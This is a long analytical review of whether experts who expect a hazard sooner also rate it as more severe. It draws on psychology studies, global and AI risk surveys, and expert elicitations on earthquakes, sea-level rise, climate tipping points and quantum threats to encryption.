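If severity makes a hazard seem more probable, it can also make it seem nearer. Suppose that a volcanologist thinks an eruption has the same chance p of starting in any year in which it has not already started. The average wait is 1/p years, and the wait until the chance of an eruption reaches 50% is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If the yearly probability p is 2%, the average wait is 50 years, and the chance that the hazard has arrived reaches 50% after about 34 years. If dread raises her estimate of p to 3%, the average wait falls to 33 years and the 50% point to about 23, so both come more than a decade sooner.

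The chance that a technology arrives in a given year usually changes as research advances, so this formula doesn't fit AI well. Even without the formula, an expert who raises the chance of arrival by every future year will also name an earlier year for the 50% point.

But dread would produce a correlation between timing and severity across experts only if it affected their estimates of arrival as well as severity. The studies by Harris and colleagues measured the probability of the bad outcome, not the probability of arrival. Dread could raise an expert's estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe from 10% to 15% while leaving her arrival date at 2045. Her severity estimate would then be biased, but it would have no connection to her date.

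### Nearness in time and nearness in thought

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, propose a more direct connection between time and probability. An event can be remote because it is far in the future, would happen far away or to strangers, or is unlikely. In their theory, people think of remote events abstractly and near ones concretely. Each kind of distance also suggests the others, so an event that seems unlikely may also seem further in the future.

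Some of the evidence comes from reaction times. Bar-Anan, Liberman, Trope and Algom (2007) showed students pictures of landscapes in which an arrow with a word on it pointed to a near or a distant spot. The students responded faster when the word matched the distance, such as "tomorrow" or "sure" on an arrow pointing to a near spot, or "year" or "maybe" on one pointing to a distant spot.

This suggests that people associate distance with uncertainty. It doesn't show that anyone changes a probability estimate after learning a date, and the experiment involved neither specialists nor hazards. AI surveys usually measure severity as the probability of a catastrophe, so if the association did affect forecasts, experts who expect AI soon would tend to give higher probabilities. The effect on how much harm experts expect is harder to predict. A person who thinks abstractly about a pandemic in 2090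 might imagine less suffering, but might also overlook the practical obstacles that would limit its spread.

### Toxicologists, doctors and weather forecasters

Toxicologists provide some of the best evidence that the affect heuristic might extend to experts. In an unpublished study from 1999, Slovic, MacGregor, Malmfors and Purchase asked members of the British Toxicology Society to give 30 chemicals a quick rating from bad to good. The toxicologists then judged the risk from a tiny exposure, less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 tended to see more risk in the chemicals they had rated as bad, although one might expect uniformly low risk ratings at such doses. The median correlation was −0.50.

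These ratings may reflect knowledge as well as feeling. A toxicologist may call benzene bad because it causes cancer and aspirin good because it relieves pain. Regulators assume that even a very small dose of some carcinogens carries some risk. A toxicologist who assumes the same has a scientific reason to rate tiny exposures to different chemicals differently.

*Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) reported an earlier survey of the same society, based on 312 completed questionnaires. Toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities. After reading technical summaries of animal studies, respondents also disagreed considerably about how toxic certain chemicals were. Employment might influence attitudes, but people who already think well of chemicals may also be more likely to take jobs in industry. Neither study of toxicologists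 asked when a hazard would arrive.

In research on medical decisions, value-induced bias is the tendency to misjudge the probability of an outcome because of how good or bad it would be. Harris discusses Wallsten's 1981 reanalysis of judgements by radiographers, who overestimated the chance that a growth was a malignant tumour rather than a benign cyst or a normal variation. Harris objects that a malignant tumour is not only the worst of these possibilities but also relatively rare, and people tend to overestimate the frequency of rare things even when they are harmless. He raises the same objection to studies in which weather forecasters overestimated the chance of severe weather. To separate the effect of severity from that of rarity, a researcher would need to compare outcomes that are equally rare but differ in severity.

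Medical practitioners overestimate the probability of disease in ordinary practice too. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021) reports that 553 practitioners gave probabilities 2 to 10 times too high in scenarios common in primary care. The researchers could not say why, although participants' comments suggested that many practitioners do not think in terms of probability. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that the practitioners may have included the cost of a missed diagnosis in their answers. This explanation resembles Harris's account of unequal costs, but the survey did not test it. Another proposed explanation is that the less experienced participants raised the average.

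Experts may therefore be subject to these effects too, but the evidence is weak. The best-controlled experiments on feelings and severity used students and other laboratory participants, while the results of the expert studies could have other explanations. The doctors and radiographers were also judging whether a disease was present, which is a different task from predicting when a hazard will arrive.

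### When one belief answers both questions

Experts' answers about timing and severity can also be related because both depend on the same belief. Suppose volcanologists disagree about how much pressurized magma lies under a volcano near a city. If there is a lot, the next eruption will come around 2035 and have a 20% chance of destroying the city. If there is little, it will come around 2075 and have a 5% chance. A volcanologist who is 80% confident that there is a lot of magma will give 2035 as her arrival date and 17% as the chance of destruction. A colleague who is only 20% confident will give 2075 and 8%.

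The volcanologist who gives the earlier date expects more harm, and neither volcanologist has made a mistake. Their beliefs are also linked in the strict sense, because each would infer from an eruption in 2035 that there had been a lot of magma, and would then put the chance of destruction at 20%.

Beliefs about how powerful a technology will be can also link forecasts of timing and severity. An expert may think that current methods will soon produce AI far more capable than people, and that such systems would be hard to control. She then has reason to expect AI to arrive soon and to be dangerous. Other experts might expect more capable AI to do less harm, for example because they think it would be better at preventing accidents. If the first expert believes in very powerful AI mainly because her friends do, her two forecasts will be consistent with each other but not well supported.

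### How to tell a bias from a shared reason

Conditional forecasts can help distinguish the two explanations. In the magma example, both volcanologists would give a 20% chance of destruction if told to assume an eruption in 2035, and 5% if told to assume one in 2075. Their disagreement about severity disappears once they assume the same date. Suppose instead that dread makes one volcanologist name an earlier date and a higher chance of destruction. She might give the same high number for both dates, while a calmer colleague gives the same low number for both. Dread would then have produced a correlation between timing and severity across the experts, even though neither expert's estimate of severity depends on the date.

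This test is suggestive at best, because experts usually disagree about more than one thing. A researcher could get stronger evidence by varying a hazard's severity while keeping the evidence about its timing the same. For example, she could give two randomly chosen groups of volcanologists identical measurements from a volcano, but tell one group that a thousand people live below it and the other that a million do. Population has no effect on when a volcano erupts, so if the second group named earlier years on average, severity would be influencing their dates without a good reason. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with payments for accurate forecasts. If the difference disappeared, the experts had probably been giving earlier dates than they believed, out of caution. If it remained, severity may have changed their beliefs about the date.

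A similar experiment on AI would be harder to interpret, because an expert who learns that the harm would be greater can have a good reason to change her forecast of when it will arrive. She might expect a pause in development, which would delay it, or a race, which would bring it sooner.

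## Are the hazards that experts think nearest also the ones they rate most severe?

Researchers have seldom asked people how bad one hazard would be at several dates. Much more often, they have asked people to rate a long list of hazards, such as swimming and nuclear power, or inflation and AI. If dread makes a hazard seem both near and terrible, the hazards people rate as nearest should often be the ones they rate as most severe. In the largest studies, the overlap is only partial, and it is hard to interpret because none of these studies asked when each hazard would arrive.

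### How quickly a hazard kills and how surely

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) studied why people fear some technologies much more than others. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, they asked members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. Two of the characteristics were immediacy, meaning how soon death follows exposure to the hazard, and severity, meaning how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal.

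The researchers simplified these ratings with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements. If the hazards that people rate as new also tend to be the ones they rate as involuntary and poorly understood, a single factor can stand in for all three characteristics. Each characteristic has a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the two. With two uncorrelated factors, the loadings roughly reproduce the correlation between any two characteristics i and j:

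$$r_{ij} \approx a_{i1}a_{j1} + a_{i2}a_{j2}.$$

For example, if immediacy loads 0.8 and 0.1 on the two factors and severity loads 0.1 and 0.9, the correlation between immediacy and severity is about 0.17. How quickly a hazard kills would then be a poor predictor of how likely an accident is to be fatal.

Immediacy and severity fell mainly on different factors. Hazards with delayed effects tended to seem new, involuntary and poorly understood, while severity went together with dread and the potential to kill many people at once. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, described a similar result for 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, with delayed harm belonging to a factor he called "unknown risk" and fatal consequences to one he called "dread risk".

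This is weak evidence about arrival dates, because immediacy here means the delay between exposure and harm. A plane crash usually kills people at once, even if the next crash is ten years away. All 30 activities also already existed, so nobody had to guess when they would arrive.

### What the experts did differently

Most of the people in these studies were not experts. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared three lay groups with fifteen professional risk assessors. Everyone ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, then scored them, giving 10 to the least risky and 200 to any that seemed twenty times as risky.

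The experts' average ratings of the hazards on the nine characteristics were similar to those of the lay groups, and the same two factors appeared in every group. But the experts' judgements of overall risk were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, including immediacy and severity. They followed the number of deaths per year so closely that *Rating the Risks* concludes the experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the experts thought it much less risky and were more worried about surgery, swimming and X-rays.

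A count of annual deaths combines how often something happens with how many people it kills each time. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the same period, estimated that the worst credible nuclear accident would promptly kill 3,300 people. With 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident that size in the next year at about 1 in 2,000,000. That averages to about one death every 600 years from such accidents. An expert who thought in annual deaths could therefore call nuclear power safe while believing that an accident could kill thousands.

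Many of the other respondents seem to have given more weight to the worst case. Almost 40% of those who estimated deaths from nuclear power expected more than 10,000 if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. They may therefore have disagreed with the experts about nuclear power partly because the two groups meant different things by risk. The study can't show whether specialists expect the nearest hazards to be the worst, because it included only fifteen experts and all the hazards it covered already existed.

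### Severity over two years and over ten

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) presents a more recent survey that does cover the future. In August and September 2025, the Forum asked leaders and experts to score the "likely impact (severity)" of 33 global risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. It averaged the scores and ranked the risks. It used answers from 1,302 people, of whom 1,105 gave at least one severity score.

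Respondents also chose the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, which is the survey's closest measure of how soon they expect a hazard to arrive. The table shows the six risks whose severity rank differs most between the two periods, and the risk ranked most severe over ten years.

| Risk | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years | Chose it as likeliest crisis in 2026 |
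|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 | 4% |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 | 1% |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 | 2% |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs | 1 | 19 | 18% |
| Economic downturn | 11 | 24 | 5% |
| Natural resource shortages | 17 | 6 | 2% |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 | 8% |

AI rises 25 places between the two periods, more than any other risk. Across the published ranks for all 33 risks, the rank correlation between the periods is about 0.5, so the two orderings are only moderately similar.

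Of the ten risks that respondents most often chose for 2026, eight are also in the top ten for severity over two years and six are in the top ten over ten years. About three would match by chance if the lists were unrelated, so nearness and severity go together to some extent. But some of this overlap comes from the question's wording, since respondents had to pick something that would be a crisis on a global scale, which excludes mild problems however soon they come.

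The severity scores have a similar problem, because a score for a fixed period can depend on timing as well as harm. Suppose one respondent would rate an AI disaster 7 whenever it happened, and puts the chance of one at 5% within two years and 50% within ten. If she rates a future without a disaster 1 and weights each outcome by its probability, her scores are about 1 and 4. Another respondent might give the same scores because he is certain AI will do some harm in both periods, but expects it to be slight at first and much greater later. Her score rises only because she thinks a disaster is more likely within ten years than within two, not because she expects it to be more severe.

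The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for AI's low rank over two years. Respondents may see its dangers as still distant, or they may count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. If respondents see the dangers as distant, much of AI's rise could reflect timing alone. But the low rank may be a poor measure of how dangerous they think AI is in the near term if they are counting those dangers elsewhere.

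It is also unclear what respondents thought they were scoring. Geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk with a lower average severity score over ten years than over two, but total harm can't be smaller over ten years, which include the first two. Some respondents were probably describing conditions around 2028 and 2036, or comparing each risk with the others on the list, rather than scoring total harm.

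AI was the eighth most common choice for a crisis in 2026, yet it came 30th for severity over two years. About 50 people (4%) chose it. A small group may have been very worried about AI while most respondents gave it low scores, and an average would hide that difference. The survey took place before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, so its near-term ranking of AI may be out of date.

### Which AI risks are worst before 2030?

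*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, compared risks within AI and defined harm more carefully. In this Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries could revise their estimates over three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters for each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163.

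For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gave them definitions covering ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
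| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Experts rated each risk by the highest severity level that any kind of harm reached, so a catastrophe could be purely financial or could be the worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that each year. If experts added up losses over the five years, a risk that cost a little more than $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic even if it killed no one.

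Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity on the five-level scale.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
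| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

False information has almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower chance of catastrophe. This can happen because the average treats each step up the scale as equal. An expert who is certain of substantial harm and one who splits her points evenly between negligible and catastrophic both produce an average of 3. The ranking of risks therefore depends on whether severity is measured by the average or by the chance of catastrophe.

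The 18 results do not show that a catastrophe is almost certain, because the chance of at least one depends on how correlated the risks are. If each risk had a chance of exactly 10%, the combined chance would be 85% with independent risks and 10% with risks that could only happen together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

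Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Each expert also rated risks in their own specialty, where they might be especially concerned. The researchers acknowledge both problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

All 24 risks have the same deadline, and nobody estimated when any of them would arrive. Each estimate is therefore the risk of a hazard occurring by a set date, like the estimates of the volcanologists Alma and Boris. Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and some of that disagreement may be about timing.

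In a rough comparison, AI risks that have already arrived do not seem consistently more or less severe than those still mostly ahead. Saeri and colleagues give privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud as examples of AI risks that harm people daily, and none of these is among the five most severe. However, false information is among the five, and people already encounter it every day.

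Experts' worries did not always match their severity estimates either. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with 20th for severity. Everyone could choose from the whole list for this question, so risks outside a person's specialty may have come to mind more easily. The severity scale may also omit some of what worries people about depending on AI.

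### Why averages for hazards can't reveal a link

Even a survey that asked for arrival dates could mislead researchers if they only compared the averages for each hazard. Suppose two experts, Greta and Hugo, estimate when each of three hazards will arrive and the chance that it will kill more than a million people if it arrives then. A researcher also asks them what that chance would be if the hazard arrived 20 years later. The last two columns show two sets of answers they might give.

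| Hazard | Expert | Arrival date | Severity at that date | 20 years later, separable beliefs | 20 years later, linked beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Greta | 2030 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Pandemic | Hugo | 2040 | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Eruption | Greta | 2050 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Eruption | Hugo | 2060 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Asteroid | Greta | 2090 | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Asteroid | Hugo | 2110 | 15% | 15% | 25% |

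The hazards with earlier average dates also have higher average severities. The average dates are 2035 for the pandemic, 2055 for the eruption and 2100 for the asteroid, and the average severities are 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. These averages alone don't show that Greta and Hugo think an early arrival makes a hazard worse.

Neither expert thinks a hazard would do more harm if it arrived sooner. With the separable beliefs, they expect the same harm after a 20-year delay. With the linked beliefs, they expect more harm from a later arrival, perhaps because growing cities will put more people in danger. Hugo also gives a later date and a higher severity than the other expert for every hazard, which is the opposite of the pattern in the averages.

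The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from group averages. Readers of all three large studies could easily make this mistake, because the main results are averages for each hazard. In the MIT study, the averages also come from different sets of experts. If the specialists in cyberattacks are more pessimistic than the specialists in privacy, cyberattacks will look more severe even if nobody has compared the two.

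Analyzing each person's answers separately, as Finucane and colleagues did with their students, would solve only part of the problem. A correlation calculated for Greta alone would show that she rates nearer hazards as more severe, whichever set of beliefs she holds. A pandemic differs from an asteroid in many ways besides its date, and any of these differences could explain why she thinks a pandemic is more likely to kill a million people.

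## How do timing and severity relate in expert judgements of earthquakes, sea level, climate tipping points and quantum computing?

Experts who study a single hazard often have a physical or mathematical model that connects its timing to its severity. The connection differs among earthquakes, sea level, climate tipping points and quantum computers, and researchers have asked experts in each field different questions.

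### Earthquakes

Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Seismologists describe the pattern with the Gutenberg–Richter law,

$$\log_{10} N(M) = a - bM,$$

where N(M) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. When b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. A region with one earthquake of magnitude 5 or more each year will have one of magnitude 6 or more every ten years on average, and one of magnitude 7 or more every hundred years. Each step also means about 32 times as much energy.

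The law describes only how often earthquakes of each size occur. Forecasters often add two assumptions, that earthquakes come at random times and that the size of each one does not depend on the time since the last. The next earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in this region then has a 1% chance of reaching magnitude 7, whether it strikes next week or in three years. A seismologist who accepts both assumptions has separable beliefs about timing and severity. She still expects the first magnitude 5 long before the first magnitude 7, so if she listed earthquake sizes by the date she expects each to first occur, the mildest would come first.

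The wait could matter if stress has to build up again after each earthquake. The motion of the Earth's plates loads a fault until it slips and releases stress, and then the loading starts over. Two simple models of this cycle assume that different quantities stay constant.

In the time-predictable model, a fault always breaks at the same level of stress but releases a varying amount, so it takes longer to reach the breaking point again after a large slip. Shimazaki and Nakata (1980), in *Time‐predictable recurrence model for large earthquakes*, supported this model with historical and geological evidence from three places around Japan where plates converge.

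In the slip-predictable model, stress on the fault falls to the same low level after each earthquake, but the level at which the fault breaks varies. A longer wait lets more stress build up, so the next earthquake is larger. The table shows what each model implies for a fault that the plates load at 4 centimetres a year.

| Years between two earthquakes | Slip in the first, time-predictable model | Slip in the second, slip-predictable model |
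|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 m | 2 m |
| 100 | 4 m | 4 m |
| 150 | 6 m | 6 m |

Only the slip-predictable model links the date of the next earthquake to its severity. In that model, a later earthquake is larger, though the difference looks modest on the magnitude scale. If the same area of fault slips twice as far, the magnitude rises by about 0.2 (two-thirds of log₁₀ 2).

Hori and Miyazaki (2009) point out in a Japanese conference abstract that the time-predictable model does not constrain the size of the next earthquake. They also report that, in the Nankai region and for several other giant earthquakes, a large earthquake and a long wait tend to be followed by a smaller earthquake and then a short wait, contrary to the slip-predictable model. They reproduced this pattern in computer simulations of a fault with a weak patch inside a strong one. The largest simulated earthquakes break the whole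 fault, while the weak patch breaks alone later in the cycle, sometimes more than once.

Neither model has done well in tests. Near Parkfield in California, similar earthquakes had struck about every 22 years, and seismologists expected another around 1988. Correig and Olive (2001), in *On the Predictability of Characteristic Earthquakes from Recurrence Times*, wrote that forecasters had applied Shimazaki and Nakata's model there "with no success". The earthquake came in 2004, after 38 years, with a magnitude of about 6. The 1934 Parkfield earthquake was about the same size but came after only 12 years, whereas the slip-predictable model implies that the two should have differed by about 0.3 in magnitude. One fault isn't enough to judge the models, but seismologists who later tested both on repeating earthquakes got better predictions by assuming a fixed interval and a fixed slip.

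Both models have nevertheless been used in forecasting. In *Probability of a Great Earthquake to Recur in the Tokai District, Japan*, Rikitake credits them with advancing the theory of how great earthquakes recur in that region.

In formal assessments of earthquake hazard, experts usually combine several models in a logic tree. Each branch is a possible model, weighted by how credible it is, and forecasters average over the branches. UCERF3, the forecast for California, uses such a tree. The weights determine how strongly timing and severity are linked in the final forecast. If a panel gave a weight of 20% to the slip-predictable model in the table and 80% to models that expect 3 metres of slip whatever the wait, the expected slip would be 2.8 metres after 50 years and 3.2 metres after 100. That is an increase of about 14%, whereas slip doubles over the same period in the slip-predictable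 model alone. Panel members who only weight models also don't give their own estimates of dates or sizes, so researchers can't check whether the two are correlated across members.

### Sea level

Rising seas have no single moment of arrival. To ask when the hazard arrives, a researcher has to choose a height, and the answer then comes from the same curve as the answer to how bad it will be. If the sea never falls, it reaches one metre by 2100 exactly when its height in 2100 is at least one metre:

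$$P(T_{1\text{ m}} \le 2100) = P(h(2100) \ge 1\text{ m}).$$

Here h is the rise in sea level and T is the date on which it reaches one metre.

Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020) repeated a survey from five years earlier, asking experts how far the sea would rise, in *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*. In a high-emissions scenario, the experts gave a 45% chance that the rise would exceed 0.98 metres, up from 42% in the first survey. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, had put the chance at 17%.

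Horton and colleagues' forecast of sea-level height is also a forecast of timing. If the sea has a 45% chance of rising more than 0.98 metres by 2100, that chance reaches 50% a little after 2100. The IPCC's lower estimate of 17% implies a later date.

For low emissions, the 106 experts whom Horton and colleagues surveyed gave a central 66% range for sea-level rise of 0.30 to 0.65 metres by 2100 and 0.54 to 2.15 metres by 2300. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below each range, sea level has an 83% chance of rising at least 0.54 metres by 2300. That height is inside the 2100 range, so the chance of reaching it by 2100 is between 17% and 83%.

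Experts who give an earlier date for one metre of sea-level rise also tend to expect a greater height in 2100, so the correlation between date and height would be negative whatever they believed about ice. If no two experts' curves cross, the expert with the earliest date also expects the greatest height, and the rank correlation is −1. Calculating it would show only that the experts had answered consistently.

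For sea level, asking about a fixed period after arrival instead of a fixed date only partly separates severity from timing. For example, two experts might both think the rise since 2000 grows with the square of time, but one expects it to reach one metre in 2070 and the other in 2140. They would expect about 2.0 and 0.5 metres in 2100. Twenty years after their respective dates for one metre, they would expect 1.65 and 1.31 metres. The gap is much smaller but remains because a sea that reaches one metre sooner is also rising faster at that point.

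New evidence can also change estimates of timing and severity together. Many upper estimates rose between the two surveys, and the experts' written comments suggest that studies of marine ice cliff instability were the reason. This is the possibility that tall cliffs at the edge of the Antarctic ice sheet collapse under their own weight and speed up the loss of ice. An expert who starts to take it more seriously must raise her estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 and expect one metre of rise sooner.

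Beliefs about timing and severity can vary independently only if severity means something other than the height of the sea, such as the number of homes that a one-metre rise would flood. That number could be larger in 2140 than in 2070 if coastal cities keep growing, or smaller if they build sea walls. Horton and colleagues' projections of height don't show whether it would be larger or smaller.

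### Climate tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change, for example in temperature, causes a disproportionately large change in part of the climate system. When experts estimate the chance of crossing one by 2100, they have to guess how much people will emit, how strongly the climate will respond and how the ice or forest will react. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) removed most of the need for the first two guesses by stating the amount of warming in the question.

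Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts completed Kriegler and colleagues' computer-based questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities. Kriegler and colleagues defined each event by the state in which it would end. Experts could decline to give a probability because they thought doing so was inappropriate or because they did not think the event would lead to dangerous climate change.

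| Event | End state | Experts who gave probabilities | Experts who did not consider it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation reorganises | Sinking of water stops in the Labrador Sea, and deep flow from the Nordic seas falls by at least 80% | 16 | 2 |
| Greenland ice sheet melts | Largely ice-free | 13 | 1 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates | West Antarctica becomes a group of islands | 14 | 0 |
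| Amazon rainforest dies back | At least half becomes seasonal forest, savannah or grassland | 10 | 3 |
| El Niño becomes more persistent | Average conditions in the Pacific shift towards El Niño | 10 | 1 |

The experts estimated the probability of triggering each event under three ranges of warming up to the year 2200: less than 2°C, 2 to 4°C, and more than 4°C above the temperature in 2000. *Triggering* an event meant starting the change or making its start inevitable. An ice sheet could pass that point centuries before it finished melting.

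Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability. Someone who thought an event possible but had little evidence could answer "0 to 60%". A third of the intervals spanned at least 50 percentage points. Even so, every expert but one gave probabilities that never fell as warming increased. Kriegler and colleagues combined the answers cautiously and calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events was at least 16% for medium warming and 56% for high warming, with a lower bound of zero for low warming. Weighting every expert equally gave lower bounds of 10% for low, 36% for medium and 69% for high warming.

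Because the question specifies the amount of warming, experts can agree about the physics while disagreeing about the timing. Suppose two experts both answer 16% for medium warming and 56% for high warming. If the first thinks medium warming has an 80% chance and high warming 20%, and the second thinks the reverse, their overall probabilities would be 24% and 48%, respectively.

The separation is not complete. Each range of warming ends in 2200, and one expert thought the world could probably still prevent the loss of Greenland's ice in 2200, however much it had warmed. The experts also had to make their own assumptions about later temperatures, which affect whether the ice survives.

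Judgements of severity can also depend on how quickly the harm unfolds. The expert who did not consider the melting of Greenland dangerous explained that even the fastest melt would take 600 years. The date when an ice sheet passes its threshold is a poor guide to that speed. Greenland could pass its threshold in 2050 and flood coasts over many centuries, while an ice sheet that passed its threshold in 2150 could disintegrate much faster.

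Kriegler and colleagues also asked experts whether learning that one tipping point had been triggered would change their probability for another. For 12 of the 20 possible pairs, most of the experts who answered saw some effect, and for 7 of those 12 they expected the first event to make the second more likely. The experts then said by what factor their probability would change. Surveys about timing and severity seldom include this kind of question, but they could ask by what factor an expert's estimate of harm would change on learning that the hazard had arrived in 2030.

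Across different amounts of warming, earlier climate tipping probably goes with more severe outcomes, since a world that warms faster should reach thresholds earlier and cross more of them. It is unknown whether timing and severity are also linked within a single range of warming, because nobody asked the experts when each event would begin.

The experts volunteered, so the group may have included too many who were already worried. Asking about a specific disaster can also make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues hoped to limit this effect by letting experts give zero as their lower probability, which they did in 71% of cases for low warming but only 10% for high warming. Earlier interviews by Zickfeld and colleagues are somewhat reassuring because they found a similar pattern, though with equally wide disagreement. They asked 12 scientists, five of whom also took part in the later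 survey, about a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation by 2100. Those who considered it possible gave probabilities of 0 to 20% for low warming and 5 to 95% for high warming.

### Quantum computing

Experts know much more about what a large quantum computer could break than about when someone will build one. Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption, and one of the main methods, RSA, is secure only because ordinary computers can't find the prime factors of very large numbers in a practical time. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer find them quickly. A quantum computer would do less damage to encryption in which both sides share a secret key. Another quantum algorithm, Grover's, cuts a search through 2ⁿ keys to about 2^(n/2) steps, so a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps to find.

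The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial sector, has published a yearly survey since 2019 about when quantum computers might be able to factor large numbers. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked 32 experts how likely it was that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone would build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit number in under 24 hours. Experts chose among seven categories, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%). The middle category ran from 30% to 70%.

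Mosca and Piani averaged these choices twice, using the bottom and then the top of each category. The averages for the ten-year period were 19% and 34%. If the averages rise in a straight line from one period to the next, the low one reaches 50% about 18 years after the survey and the high one about 13 years after it.

The latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, gives earlier dates. The 26 experts Mosca and Piani surveyed for it put the chance at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen, so the same calculation now gives about 10 and 15 years. The high average for ten years had changed little before that, rising from 31% in 2023 to 34% in 2024 (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*).

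The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts that so small a survey can distinguish a real change of opinion from noise. Ivezic notes that the number of respondents fell from 37 to 26 in two years, that none of the 26 is based in China, and that two or three people switching categories can move the averages noticeably. But an expert who moves up by one category raises the high average by at most 1.5 percentage points, so three such moves explain less than a third of the 15-point rise. A change in who answered could explain more. Experts also had new reasons to expect the machine sooner. In May 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than one million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, down from an estimate of 20 million in 2019.

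Gidney's result changed how soon a machine could break RSA, but not what would happen to RSA if it did. This is why the survey can concentrate on dates. None of the main questions in the 2024 edition covers how serious the consequences would be, and the section titled "Potential Concerns" is about obstacles that might stop anyone from building the machine. Mosca and Piani took the seriousness for granted when they designed the survey. They explain that they made the lowest probability categories narrow because, for such a consequential risk, the difference between 1% and 5% matters more than the difference between 30% and 35%. Ivezic reports that the core question was the same in 2025. Without answers about severity, nobody can calculate a correlation between date and severity from these surveys.

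Mosca co-founded evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, and the 2024 edition declares this as a potential conflict of interest. Many respondents work on building quantum computers, so they are well informed but may be optimistic about progress.

The harm to society is less certain than the harm to RSA, and it does depend on the date. Organisations can replace RSA with encryption that quantum computers are not expected to break, and the United States issued its first standards for such methods in 2024. Replacement takes years. In the meantime, an attacker can copy encrypted messages and store them until a quantum computer exists. Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. An organisation may fail to protect its data if

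$$T_{\text{shelf life}} + T_{\text{migration}} > T_{\text{threat}},$$

where the shelf life is how long the data must stay secret, migration is the time needed to replace the encryption, and the threat time is how long until an attacker has the machine.

A quantum computer that can break current encryption would do more harm if it arrived sooner, even if it were no more powerful. For example, a hospital might have to keep each record secret for ten years and need seven years to change its encryption. If the computer arrives in ten years, records sent at any time during those seven years are at risk. If it arrives in fifteen, only records from the last two years of the migration are at risk, and if it arrives in seventeen or later, none are. An early date could also lead organisations to rush the migration. Mosca and Piani (2022), in *2021 Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, warn that this can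 create weaknesses that attackers with ordinary computers could exploit.

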